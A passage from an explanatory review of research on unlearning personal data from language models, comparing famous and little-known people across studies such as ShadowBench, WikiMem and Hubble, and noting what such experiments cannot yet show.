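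*ShadowBench* has a direct comparison of famous and little-known people, using questions that describe the person without the name. After NPO on Qwen3-8B, Maharjan and Liu found more surviving knowledge about the little-known targets in two of three fields:

| Field | Famous target: correct answers | Little-known target: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 90.0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 60.0% |
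| Film | 36.6% | 62.5% |

They conclude that leaks about little-known people are the more serious privacy risk, because a filter that looks for names would miss them. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since the benchmark has an average of only 8 to 11 questions for each little-known person, and one answer can move a score by around ten points. The results also leave out scores on direct questions, which would show how much the model had forgotten about each target. Even the little-known targets had Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences.

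### What would a private person ask a model to forget?

Even if rare facts are easier to remove, someone must first find out which ones the model holds. Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem for this purpose, with sentence templates for 243 kinds of personal fact. To test one fact, the method puts the true value and each of 100 false ones into the same sentence and checks whether the model gives the true one the highest probability. It corrects for what the model would predict for an unspecified person or for someone with a similar name.

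Staufer tested what models had memorised about 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people, using five basic facts such as occupation and birthplace. By a strict measure that requires consistency across different wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known group and 22.4% of the facts about the lesser-known group. In Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, Staufer found no memorised facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. A developer who received an unlearning request from one of them might have nothing to remove. If the person supplied a list of facts anyway, unlearning it could still damage the model's other knowledge, as Kim and colleagues found with facts that a model had never learned.

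All 200 people have entries in Wikidata, so someone has already written down the answers. The dentist's facts exist only in her own account and on scattered pages, so a developer would have to collect more personal data about her to test the model. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their own names.

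A model's correct answers in such checks may be guesses rather than memories. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy, in two studies with 458 participants. Some features are easy to guess from a name, which can suggest a person's sex or first language. A model retrained without any text about the person would make the same guesses, so we shouldn't expect unlearning to remove them.

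The opposite error is also likely, because a model may hold facts that a simple question doesn't bring out. *Hubble* inserted each biography into the pretraining text between 0 and 256 times. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already knew most of a biography could infer the missing details with nearly 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. An attacker who knew only the name was much less accurate. Asking "Where did she study?" could therefore miss a fact about the dentist that an old classmate could extract.

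Membership inference doesn't solve this. On the largest *Hubble* model, trained on 500 billion tokens, the AUC of the simplest attack rose with the number of copies of a biography:

| Copies in the training text | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With one copy, the attack did barely better than guessing, so a tester would see almost the same result whether unlearning had removed the biography, failed to remove it or never been necessary.

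Timing matters as well as frequency. When the biographies and other inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a smaller *Hubble* model showed no memory of them by the end. A page about the dentist might have left no measurable trace simply because it came early, while new pages about King appear throughout training.

### The comparison nobody has made

No study has removed a person without a Wikipedia or Wikidata entry from a model that learned about them in ordinary pretraining. Nor has any study taken famous and obscure people the model knew equally well, removed both with the same settings, and compared the damage to neighbour knowledge and the results of a relearning test. Unless the model knew both equally well to begin with, a low score for an obscure person after unlearning may only reflect how little it knew before.

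*Hubble* has almost everything such an experiment needs. Its biographies were added during pretraining, the number of copies is known, and matching models were trained without them. The researchers tested three unlearning methods, but only on biographies with 256 copies. They tried to remove half of these and checked the other half for damage. No method reduced the model's knowledge of the first half to the level of a model trained without the biographies while leaving the other half intact.

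Repeating the test with biographies that appeared 4, 16 and 64 times in the training data would show whether rarer people are easier to remove without damaging what the model knows about others. The test would still leave out a real person's links to employers, relatives and towns. For biographies that appeared only once, the experimenters would first need a better way to detect whether the model had learned anything from them.
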